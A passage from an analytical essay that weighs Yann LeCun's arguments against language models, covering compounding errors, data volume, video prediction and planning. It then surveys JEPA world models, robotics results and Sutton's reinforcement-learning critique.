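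### Compounding errors

LeCun's best-known argument is a line of algebra. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a lecture at Harvard, he called language models "doomed" because they write one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.01, the chance that the whole answer is correct is 37% at 100 tokens and about 0.004% at 1,000. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

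The algebra is right, so the dispute is about whether it describes real models. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind it: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error.

The last assumption matters most. If the model catches and repairs 99% of its errors, only one token in 10,000 does lasting damage, and the probability of a correct answer at 1,000 tokens rises from 0.004% to 90%. But the probability still declines as the answer gets longer. It falls to 37% at 10,000 tokens, and a model working on a hard problem can easily write that much.

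That calculation gives the model a single chance to repair each error. A model that has gone wrong can also notice the problem later, and Miranda suggests describing this with two states, on track and off track. If e is the chance per token of going off track and r is the chance per token of getting back, then the probability of being on track in a long answer settles at

r / (r + e)

If e is 0.01 and r is 0.1, this is 91%, and it stays there no matter how long the answer gets. Miranda proposes testing whether this curve or LeCun's fits models that work with an automatic checker, but reports no results.

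Reasoning models violate the assumption that errors are permanent. DeepSeek's model learned to write out checks and second attempts because its reward depended on the final answer, so a mistake that it later corrected barely reduced that reward. LeCun's definition of e excludes such mistakes, because an answer that the model can still correct is not yet outside the correct set. So e is the rate of mistakes that the model cannot correct, which may be far lower than the rate of visible mistakes. If an agent writes a million tokens during a task and succeeds half the time, his formula implies that e is about 0.0000007. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of the argument, but it too assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

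LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence of errors was a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). By September 2025 he had added "assuming independence of errors" to his slides, PPC Land reported, though he still called the accumulation of errors unfixable. Real errors tend to cluster. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model that misreads a constraint early in an answer and then gets everything that depends on it wrong. For a given average error rate, clustered errors leave more answers with no errors than independent errors would.

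Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, question the assumption of a constant error rate. They cite evidence that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, and they suggest that these "key" tokens carry most of the risk:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. Separating the two rates doesn't by itself make long answers more likely to be correct. If 90 tokens in 1,000 are key and the average error rate is still 1%, all the errors could fall on those 90, at a rate of 11% each. The probability of a correct answer is then about 0.002%, slightly lower than if the errors were spread evenly. The formula gives long answers better odds only if k grows more slowly than the answer's length, as it might if even a long argument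 depends on a limited number of decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and have not fitted their formula to data.

The argument still holds to some extent when a model can't detect its own mistakes. A programming agent gets an error message when its code fails, but a model that gets a date wrong receives no such signal and may give the same wrong date on every attempt. Errors can also compound in a world model that plans several steps ahead, because it has to build each prediction on the last one. LeCun accepts that detailed predictions get harder further into the future, and he proposes making longer-range predictions more abstract.

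### How much data does a child see?

LeCun also argues that text is too small a source to learn from. In its current form, the argument compares the text available for training with what a four-year-old has seen. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, an interview with LeCun published by an investor in AMI Labs, gives the figures for the child. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has about a million nerve fibres leading from each eye, each carrying about one byte a second:

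16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

The public text on the internet also comes to about 10^14 bytes, according to *LeCun at RAISE*, French Tech Journal's report on his July 2026 talk. LeCun estimates that a person would need about 400,000 years to read the text used to train a modern language model.

At Harvard in 2024, LeCun assumed 10 bytes a second for each fibre and 2 × 10^13 bytes of training text, which gave the child more than 50 times as much data as the language model. By September 2025, he had cut his estimate for the child tenfold, to 1.1 × 10^14 bytes, and more than quadrupled his figure for the text, to 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. If the two amounts are now about equal, quantity can't explain why a child understands things that a language model doesn't. The explanation would have to be the kind of data or the way the child learns from it.

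Bytes are also a poor measure of what a learner can gain. By LeCun's figures, someone who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 billion bytes, as much as several thousand long books contain, and learns almost nothing. Random noise is no more useful, because none of its many surprises helps to predict the next one. A byte is useful only if it gives the learner new information that it can use again. Text probably has a much higher proportion of useful bytes, because a writer has already chosen what was worth recording.

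LeCun's argument against predicting video depends on much the same point. He thinks most visual detail is unpredictable and a good system should discard it. If he is right, a large part of the child's 10^14 bytes shouldn't count as training data.

Writers leave out of text what every reader already knows, such as that a full cup spills when someone tilts the tray under it. A child sees thousands of events like that. People born blind become generally intelligent without any of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, so vision isn't essential. But they still hear, touch things and move around, so their example doesn't show that text would be enough.

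According to The Korea Herald's *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (2026), LeCun said in October that language models capture knowledge from images and video as well as text. In his view, they lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect.

### Why predicting video is harder than predicting text

LeCun spent about ten years training networks to predict video pixel by pixel, and he told Gamble that it was essentially a failure. He blames the failure on the difference between words and pixels. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can give each one a probability. But the number of possible greyscale images that are 256 pixels square, with 256 shades, is more than 157,000 digits long, and no network could list a probability for each one.

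His example is a pen that someone balances upright on a hand and then lets go. Anyone can predict that it will fall, but nobody can predict the direction, let alone every pixel of the next frame. Suppose the pen is equally likely to land at −1, on the left, or at +1, on the right, and a network has to predict a single position, p. Its expected squared error is

½(p − 1)² + ½(p + 1)² = p² + 1

The training error is smallest when p is 0, so the network learns to predict 0, where the pen never lands. In video, the same kind of averaging produces a blur.

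A network can handle the huge number of possible images by generating an image one patch at a time, just as language models handle the 10^5000 possible passages of 1,000 tokens by predicting one token at a time. It can also avoid the blur by picking one possible future at random, such as the pen falling to the left. LeCun knows these methods, and he told Manyika that cutting video into tokens "doesn't work that well". He thinks that generating plausible details is still wasteful when those details don't matter. He may be right, but this is a claim about efficiency that only experiments can settle.

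The argument also applies less to language models than to video generators, because a language model doesn't have to predict pixels. It can take a picture as input and learn to predict only the words that follow, such as a caption, an answer or an instruction to a robot. The sentence "the pen will fall" is already the kind of prediction LeCun wants, because it keeps what matters and leaves out the direction in which the pen falls. He compares good representations to scientific ideas such as the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without tracking its molecules. That law is in the text used to train language models.

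Words are less useful for fine physical control. "Grip the egg gently" doesn't specify how much force to use, and a robot needs an exact value many times a second. LeCun said in July that for video and industrial sensor data, language models were "completely useless, essentially". Tests on robots now provide some evidence about his claim.

### World models and planning

LeCun uses "world model" to mean a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. Planning then means searching for a series of actions that leads to the desired state. He argues that language models can neither make such predictions nor plan. He says they only produce one token after another, and that a pure language model contains no search.

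The best-known evidence on whether prediction can produce a world model is fairly old. In 2022, a network trained on Othello games learned to represent the board. In 2024, a study of a network trained on routes through New York found that its internal street map was full of errors. Each network learned from a single kind of sequence, so these results can't show how good the world models inside today's much larger systems are.

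Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) take LeCun's side in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*. They accept that language models represent some facts about objects, positions and physical regularities, but point out that nothing in the training objective forces these representations to be consistent. To test this, they wrote the rules of a new game in plain language and converted them into a simulator that tracks the exact state of play. Agents trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator won about 79% of their games, while language models working from text won 11%. The language models made illegal moves and lost track of the state.

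However, the comparison favoured the agents, which had practised the game and could read its exact state. A fairer one would give the language models practice too, or let them write a simulator from the rules and use it to plan.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does something similar in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model chose which notes to keep as it played. The model recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact algebraic notation, and it built custom tools. By LeCun's definition, a set of rules that predicts the effect of each move is a world model. GPT-6 Astra worked out this world model by playing and kept it in its notes, not in its weights.

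LeCun could reply that such a system is no longer a pure language model. He told Manyika that when software generates many candidate answers and a second network picks the best, the combination does search, in a very primitive way. He told Gamble that written chains of thought are an extremely inefficient way to get a text predictor to approach reasoning. At Harvard he had also objected that a language model performs a fixed number of steps between input and output. The number is fixed for each token, but a model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning runs the whole network 1,000 times before it answers.

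The narrow claim includes reinforcement learning and scaffolds, so the limits of a pure language model don't refute it. LeCun's remaining argument is that search should take place in an abstract space rather than in words. He gives the example of a trip from New York to Paris. A traveller first decides to get to the airport, then to take a taxi, then to walk down to the street, and never plans the whole journey as a series of muscle movements. But language is well suited to the upper levels of such a plan, since each of these steps can be stated in a short phrase. Words are least useful at the lowest level, where the traveller has to move an arm or a leg.

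Searching in words may also take a lot of compute, but the mathematical results of 2026 show how much it can achieve when a checker can reject bad attempts.

### Cats, teenagers and robots

LeCun often supports his arguments with everyday examples. In his 2024 lecture, he said that any ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table in one attempt, any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, and any house cat can plan complex actions, but that AI could do none of this. At Brown University in April 2026, he called existing AI systems "completely helpless" in the physical world. In July he was still asking why there were no household robots and no level-five cars, which can drive themselves anywhere.

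The comparison with a teenager leaves out a lot of training. A 17-year-old starts driving lessons after 17 years of seeing and moving, and has probably watched other people drive for much of that time. The 20 hours of lessons correspond to a short period of practice after pretraining. But Waymo's cars needed far more practice than that, including billions of simulated miles, so LeCun is right that people learn new physical skills with much less practice.

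*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave language models a similar chance to practise. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. It had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. Artificial Analysis then scored it on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

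Real robots are harder to control, but language models have improved quickly at controlling them too. The robotics company XDOF tests models by having a two-armed robot attempt 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, according to QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra Lands Another Blow on Embodied Models* (2026), a Chinese report. The newer model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt. No model had unfolded the shirt in 143 earlier attempts.

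Language models now rank first and second on a robotics index kept by the evaluation company Playground, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. But the company says robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

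Some of the failures look like the lack of common sense that LeCun describes. Xinzhiyuan's *Upset at RoboColiseum*, another Chinese report, covers an October test of four leading models in simulation. They beat specialised robot systems at following instructions and understanding space, but did worse at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands, so it could carry out the right grip but hadn't chosen it without being told.

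GPT-6 Astra also did better when it had a record of its earlier actions. It put a block into a box in all four test layouts with the record, but in only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block and then repeated the same failed movement.

Specialised systems can be more reliable on narrow jobs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The models are made for robots, so the result supports the claim about deep learning more than the claim about language models.

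The description "completely helpless" is therefore out of date, although GPT-6.2 Astra still fails more than half its attempts with the two-armed robot, and no robot has a ten-year-old's range of skills. The tests don't show where the models' physical ability comes from. If it comes mainly from images or simulated practice rather than text, LeCun could still be right about what text alone can teach.

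LeCun's goal also differs from AGI as defined here. He dislikes the term "AGI" because he thinks human intelligence is specialised, and he wants machines with the kind of intelligence found in both animals and people. A language model that could do most office and scientific work but not clear a table would not meet his goal, though it would still count as AGI here.

### What LeCun grants about code and mathematics

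At Harvard in 2024, LeCun listed help with writing code as a strength of language models, and reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators and search engines as weaknesses. He now considers mathematics a strength. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams. *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026), a Korean report on the event, quotes him as saying that outside mathematics and software, AI only replays knowledge that people have already built up.

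This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's argument about compounding errors, which makes no exception for mathematics. His argument implies that long proofs should be especially hard for language models, because one false step can ruin a proof. If language models can produce long proofs anyway, writing one token at a time isn't the barrier he described in 2024.

LeCun told Gamble that code and mathematics are an exception because manipulating symbols is itself the substance of reasoning in those fields. In his view, language models will never master everyday tasks that require common sense and planning. But code and mathematics also have the automatic checkers that RLVR needs. LeCun told Manyika that a system can test a program or a proof for itself, whereas most other answers need a human judge, and no company can pay people to cover every question that users might ask.

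The two explanations predict different things. If success depends on the work being symbolic, language models should do well at drafting contracts, which is symbolic but hard to check automatically, and struggle with simulated robots. If success depends on automatic checking, simulated robots should be easier than contracts, because software can check whether the robot put the cup on the shelf. The rapid progress with robots in late 2026 and the slower progress on work that needs human judgement both fit the second explanation better. But developers may simply have put more effort into robots.

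LeCun's explanation would commit him to more than he seems to intend. Lawyers, accountants and historians also work mainly with words and numbers, so if symbolic work suits language models, they should eventually be able to do a large part of the cognitive work that defines AGI. To avoid that conclusion, he would have to argue that these jobs depend on common sense about people and events in a way that mathematics does not.

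## World models learned from video and action

LeCun proposed the alternative he now pursues in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. His position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), describes a machine that learns mainly by watching, predicts the results of its possible actions, and picks the actions with the best predicted results. He said that almost all of the paper's ideas were older. Researchers have since built working versions of the machine's central part, the learned world model, usually with a simple planner attached.

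### The modules and the planning loop

The 2022 design has six modules:

- Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into an estimate of the state of the world.
- The world model predicts the state that would follow a proposed action, and fills in what the sensors miss.
- The cost module gives each state a single number, which is high for bad states.
- The actor proposes actions.
- Short-term memory stores states and their costs.
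- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. Perception estimates the present state, s[0]. The actor proposes a series of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on, and the world model predicts each new state from the one before:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

The cost module scores every predicted state, and the scores add up to a total for the plan:

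F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor changes the actions to lower F and reruns the prediction until it has a plan with a low F. The robot carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers have used loops like this since the 1950s, usually writing the equations for the machine's behaviour by hand. LeCun wants the machine to learn those equations.

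Every module is differentiable, which means software can calculate how a small change in an action would change F. The actor can so improve a plan by gradient descent on the actions, without changing the network's weights. If the choices are discrete, it has to search instead. With four possible moves at each step, there are 64 plans of three moves and about a million plans of ten, so checking every plan soon becomes impractical.

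The cost has two parts. The first is the intrinsic cost, which engineers set by hand. In a robot, it might rise with damage or a low battery. LeCun wants it to stay fixed during learning so that the machine's basic drives can't drift. The second, the critic, is a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so the planner doesn't have to simulate everything far ahead.

Planning every movement would be slow, so the design also includes a policy network that maps a state directly to an action. It learns by imitating the plans that the planner finds.

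LeCun proposed stacking world models for long tasks, such as his example of a trip from New York to Paris. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) explains that the high-level plan sets sub-goals and the lower level finds movements that achieve them.

LeCun acknowledged that he didn't know whether a stacked version could learn from video. He called the configurator the "most mysterious" part because the paper doesn't specify how it would divide a task into sub-goals.

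### How a JEPA learns

LeCun's proposed world model is a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It learns from pairs of observations, such as a video frame, x, and the next frame, y. An encoder network turns each frame into a code, which is a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes the code of x and the action that came between the frames, a, and predicts the code of y. The loss measures how far the prediction is from the real code:

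loss = ‖Pred(Enc(x), a) − Enc(y)‖²

Suppose the code has two numbers, and the encoder has learned to use them for a cup's horizontal position and its height. The code of x is (2, 0), and the robot pushes the cup one unit to the right. The predictor outputs (2.9, 0), the code of y is (3, 0), and the loss is 0.1² = 0.01. Neither code includes the pattern on the wallpaper, so the predictor never has to reproduce it.

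Gradient descent trains the encoder and the predictor together. The encoder can lower the loss by leaving out anything the predictor can't predict, such as the movement of leaves in the wind.

But a planner can't ignore some unpredictable things, such as whether a car approaching a fork will go left or right. LeCun's design handles these by giving the predictor an extra input, z. Setting z to 0 could produce the prediction for the left branch, and setting it to 1 the prediction for the right. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, two of the main systems built since then, have no such input and make a single prediction.

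### Representation collapse

The loss above can fall to zero without the network learning anything. This happens if the encoder gives every image the code (0, 0) and the predictor always outputs (0, 0). Researchers call this representation collapse. It can happen in a JEPA because the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target. It doesn't happen in a language model, because the target is a token in the text, which training can't change.

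One remedy is to also train the network on mismatched pairs and penalise it if it rates them as compatible. LeCun argued against these contrastive methods because they could need enormous quantities of mismatched examples when the codes contain many numbers. Most JEPAs use one of three other remedies.

**A slow-moving target encoder.** The network keeps two copies of the encoder. Gradient descent trains the first, which encodes x. The second encodes y, and its weights are a running average of the first copy's weights:

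new target weights = m × old target weights + (1 − m) × current encoder weights

If m is 0.999, the target encoder moves a thousandth of the way towards the current encoder at each step. The gradient never reaches the target encoder, so training can't reduce the loss by pulling that encoder's output towards the prediction. The useless solution still exists, but in practice training usually avoids it. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, note that theorists still understand this method poorly and that in general it doesn't minimise any well-defined loss.

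**Variance and covariance terms.** VICReg, a method from 2021, adds a penalty if any number in the code varies too little across a batch of images. If the required standard deviation is 1 and every image has the same code, each number incurs the full penalty. An encoder could still satisfy this rule by copying one useful number into every position, so a second penalty discourages correlations between the numbers.

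*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) requires the codes of many images to form an isotropic Gaussian, a round, bell-shaped cloud. Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so its regulariser, SIGReg, projects the codes onto many random lines and tests whether the points on each line follow the same bell curve. If the points follow that curve on every possible line, the whole cloud has the right shape. A collapsed encoder fails the test badly because it puts all the points in one place on every line.

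LeJEPA needs no second encoder. Balestriero and LeCun proved that the Gaussian shape minimises the worst-case error on later tasks. They tested the method on more than 60 architectures with up to 1.8 billion weights.

Preventing collapse doesn't ensure that the code contains useful information. If the colour of the room varies between clips of a moving robot but stays constant within each clip, an encoder could satisfy every variance rule and predict perfectly by recording the colour, without recording the robot's position.

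### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested the approach on real robots. They first trained an encoder with up to a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict the codes of the hidden parts, using a slowly updated target encoder to prevent collapse. This stage used no labels or action records.

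They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each action was a list of seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The researchers set each task with a photograph of the desired result. The planner sampled hundreds of actions, kept those whose predicted code was closest to the photograph's code, sampled new actions near them, and repeated this ten times.

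The team tested the system, V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations using more than a million recorded robot trajectories. Each figure is the success rate over 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
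| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but 20 attempts give only a rough estimate. A measured rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate between about 40% and 85%. The robot also succeeded far more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it alone, even though the longer task includes a grasp, so the details of the set-up must matter a good deal.

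For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The software moved from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps. People therefore did the work that LeCun had assigned to the upper levels of the hierarchy. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

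Assran and colleagues give two reasons why longer plans are hard. Prediction errors accumulate when the model builds each prediction on the last, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. LeCun also criticized language models for accumulating errors.

The same team compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which they adapted to predict the results of robot actions. Both systems planned only one action ahead. Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action using 80 samples per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds using 800. Per sample, predicting codes was about 150 times faster than generating video. Cosmos reached the right position in 80% of attempts but never completed a pick-and-place task. The speed difference supports LeCun's view that generating every detail is wasteful. The success rates are weaker evidence, because Cosmos had fewer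 samples to choose from and, as far as the team knew, nobody had used it to control a robot before.

### LeWorldModel

V-JEPA 2 learned to see first and to predict actions later, with its encoder frozen. LeWorldModel, from March 2026, learns both together from raw video, and its loss has only two terms:

loss = prediction error + λ × SIGReg

The closest earlier system, PLDM, had seven terms and six settings to tune, while LeWorldModel has only one setting that matters, λ. The model is tiny by current standards, with 15 million weights, and can be trained on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It compresses each frame into 192 numbers.

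Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks. It beat both PLDM and DINO-WM at pushing a block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM, which uses an encoder that other researchers had already trained on about 124 million images, did slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions. But LeWorldModel planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

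Both rivals beat it on the easiest task, moving a dot between two rooms. The team tentatively suggests that this is because SIGReg forces the codes to spread out in 192 dimensions, though the dot's position needs only two.

A linear formula could recover the block's position from the codes very accurately (a correlation of 0.986) and its angle fairly accurately (0.902). The model's prediction error rose sharply when the researchers made an object jump to another place, which suggests it had learned that objects don't normally move that way. A sudden change of colour had a weaker and statistically insignificant effect.

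Its codes also lost some useful detail. When the team trained a separate network to turn the codes back into pictures, the pictures showed the general scene correctly but didn't fully preserve the angle of the robot's gripper. A model that leaves out details because they are hard to predict may lose some that the robot needs. The model also plans only over short horizons, and it needs recordings that include the robot's actions, which most internet video lacks.

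### What a JEPA provably recovers

Two papers from late May 2026 examined how far such models can be trusted. The first, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026), asked when an encoder's codes would match the hidden variables of an imagined world, such as the positions and speeds of objects. The encoder sees only images, which a camera produces from those variables in some complicated way.

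The proof applies if each hidden variable follows a bell curve and changes gradually and randomly. Let ρ be the correlation between a variable's value at one moment and at the next. Any number in the code is a mixture of a straight-line function of the hidden variables, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃ that add up to one. The correlation between its successive values is

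w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

If ρ is 0.9, a purely linear code has a correlation of 0.9, while a code that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. LeJEPA's training favours codes that change little from one moment to the next, so any nonlinear distortion raises the loss, and the best code is a linear copy of the hidden variables, apart from a rotation. A planner can then find the same plans using the code as it would using the hidden variables, as long as the costs don't depend on the rotation.

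The team also proved the converse, that only the bell curve gives the guarantee among worlds of this general kind. They checked the proofs in Lean, apart from some standard background results.

An experiment with a simulated two-jointed arm showed how much this condition matters. When the researchers sampled the joint angles at random from a bell curve, the codes explained 95% of the variation in the angles. When they used recordings of the arm pursuing goals, in which it visited some positions constantly and others hardly ever, the codes never explained more than 50% of the variation overall, and plans based on them were less efficient.

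Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through nearly random exploration. A robot in a laboratory can do this, but internet video mostly shows people and animals acting on purpose, so the guarantee probably doesn't cover the largest source of data. The method can still work without the guarantee. An image encoder trained with LeJEPA identified features such as pose and lighting with 67.7% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for a leading method trained on the same images.

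The second paper, *stable-worldmodel* (2026), provides a common set of tests for world models, including LeWorldModel. Researchers can change the colours, shapes, lighting or physics of a simulated scene and see whether a model still works. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), the tests show that current models remain brittle.

Later papers tried to relax the conditions of the proof. The angles of a robot's joints wrap around, so 359° is next to 1°, but the two are far apart in a Gaussian distribution. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to curved spaces, such as the circle of joint angles, and shows that a target distribution of the wrong shape distorts planned paths.

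Rotation is another problem, because each number in a rotated code may mix an object's position with its speed. *DSReg* (2026) presents a method for recovering each variable separately, and *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proves that training on actions can also do this under certain assumptions. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) more directly trains pairs of codes to reveal how far the robot's joints moved. This helps the robot, but it requires measurements that ordinary video doesn't contain.

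SIGReg also may not do what the theory assumes, and a year after LeJEPA appeared, researchers still disagreed about the basic training target. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that LeJEPA's codes don't form the round cloud, because training also pushes related codes to be similar, which conflicts with that shape. Their looser replacement matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image test with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. But Klindt and colleagues proved that small departures from the ideal cause only small errors, so the finding weakens their guarantee but doesn't invalidate it.

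### World models that generate what they predict

Other groups have kept reconstructing images. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the usual design, in which an encoder compresses each image, a memory combines it with the past, a dynamics network predicts the next compressed state, and a decoder turns that state back into an image. The decoder makes collapse much less of a problem, since a constant code can't reproduce different pictures. It also lets people see what the model predicts.

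Dreamer, a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains a policy network inside such a model. The policy acts in imagined sequences and learns from the rewards predicted there. After training, it can act without consulting the world model, so it doesn't need a slow search before each move. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned entirely from recorded play to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which takes thousands of actions. That is far longer than any of the JEPA tasks above, but Dreamer 4 needs rewards that define the task, while a JEPA planner can take a new goal without further training.

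Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into an explorable scene and can create a wide variety of places to train other agents. When it was released in August 2025, it produced 24 frames a second, but a scene stayed consistent for only a few minutes, and the user's actions were mostly limited to moving around.

World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, builds three-dimensional scenes instead of video. Its first product, Marble, turns text, photographs or video into a scene that a user can save, edit and export. The geometry stays the same when the user looks away, which is hard to ensure with a video generator. But a saved scene mainly records where things are, and a robot also needs to predict what will happen if it pushes them.

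Generated video can look realistic even when its physics is wrong. *WorldBench* (2026) tested leading generative models, including Cosmos, and found that thrown balls followed a plausible curve but did not accelerate downwards at the correct 9.8 metres per second squared. An object dropped from rest should fall 4.9 metres in the first second. If a model used an acceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the object would fall only 3.5 metres. A viewer might not notice the error, but a robot relying on the prediction would reach for the object 1.4 metres too high.

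### AMI Labs, scale and deep learning

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. According to Tech Times, this was reportedly the largest first funding round in European history. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the health AI company Nabla, runs the business. In early June, AMI Labs had about a dozen staff, no product and a research plan spanning years.

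The main published evidence for its approach comes from elsewhere. V-JEPA 2 is Meta's work, and the papers on LeWorldModel and the May proof give LeCun's affiliation as New York University and include researchers from other institutions. These papers show that the core idea works on small problems and, with help, on a real robot arm. None of them demonstrates the hierarchical planning that LeCun considers essential to intelligent behaviour.

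A founder of a rival company has said that world models are at about the level of GPT-2, the 2019 language model that wrote passable paragraphs but was of little practical use. The comparison fits at least in size, since V-JEPA 2's encoder has about a billion weights and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. It is unknown whether an increase in size like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would bring similar gains, because robot actions are much scarcer than text.

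LeCun's programme also depends on scaling, although he wrote in 2022 that scaling was not enough. Assran and colleagues measured the effect of scaling on six tests of recognising actions and objects. Increasing the training set from 2 million videos to 22 million raised average accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, and growing the encoder from 300 million weights to a billion added 1.5. Longer training added another 0.8, and longer, higher-resolution clips brought the total gain to 4.0 points, to reach 88.2%. On a harder test, predicting what a cook would do one second later, the larger encoder raised the score from 32.7 to 38.0.

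The programme also relies almost entirely on deep learning. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* points out that every module in the 2022 design is a network trained by gradient descent, except for the actor and the hand-written intrinsic cost. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel use transformers for both the encoder and the predictor, and they predict each new frame from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next token. They differ from language models in their data and loss, so an AGI built this way might well still use transformers.

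So far, though, these systems have seen, predicted and moved things, which is only a small part of the cognitive work AGI would have to do. V-JEPA 2 needed a language model to answer questions about a video. Assran and colleagues connected its encoder to one, and the combination scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a leading result for its size. They also want to connect the robot planner to a language model, so that people can tell a robot what to do instead of showing it a photograph.

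## Learning from experience and learning after training

LeCun objects mainly to the data language models learn from and how they predict it. Other critics object to how and when the models learn. A language model learns mostly by imitating text people wrote, and its developer then freezes the weights. Richard Sutton and David Silver, leading reinforcement learning researchers, want systems that learn from the results of their own actions for as long as they run. Steven Byrnes argues that nothing in a context window can replace changes to the weights.

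### What Sutton thinks is missing

In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel said that Sutton thinks language models are a dead end. Sutton said that a language model has no goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. Without a goal, no answer is right or wrong, so the model has nothing to test its knowledge against. He also said that it learns what a person would say in a situation, when it should learn what would happen if it acted. It doesn't learn after training either, so a surprising reply from a user doesn't change its weights.

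His alternative is an agent with a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards. Rewards can be rare, since the founder of a start-up may wait ten years for one. Sutton's solution is temporal difference learning, in which the agent learns a value function, V, that predicts the future reward from each situation and corrects the prediction after every step:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

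Here s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, r is any reward received in between, γ is a discount on later rewards, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a chess program puts its chance of winning at 0.5, captures a piece, and then puts it at 0.7. With no reward yet and no discount, the bracket comes to 0.2. That rise reinforces the capture before the game ends. DeepSeek's method instead gives every token in an answer the same score, so a good step in a failed attempt becomes less likely. But developers can add a value function to a language model, so this is a reason to improve the reinforcement learning rather than give up the model.

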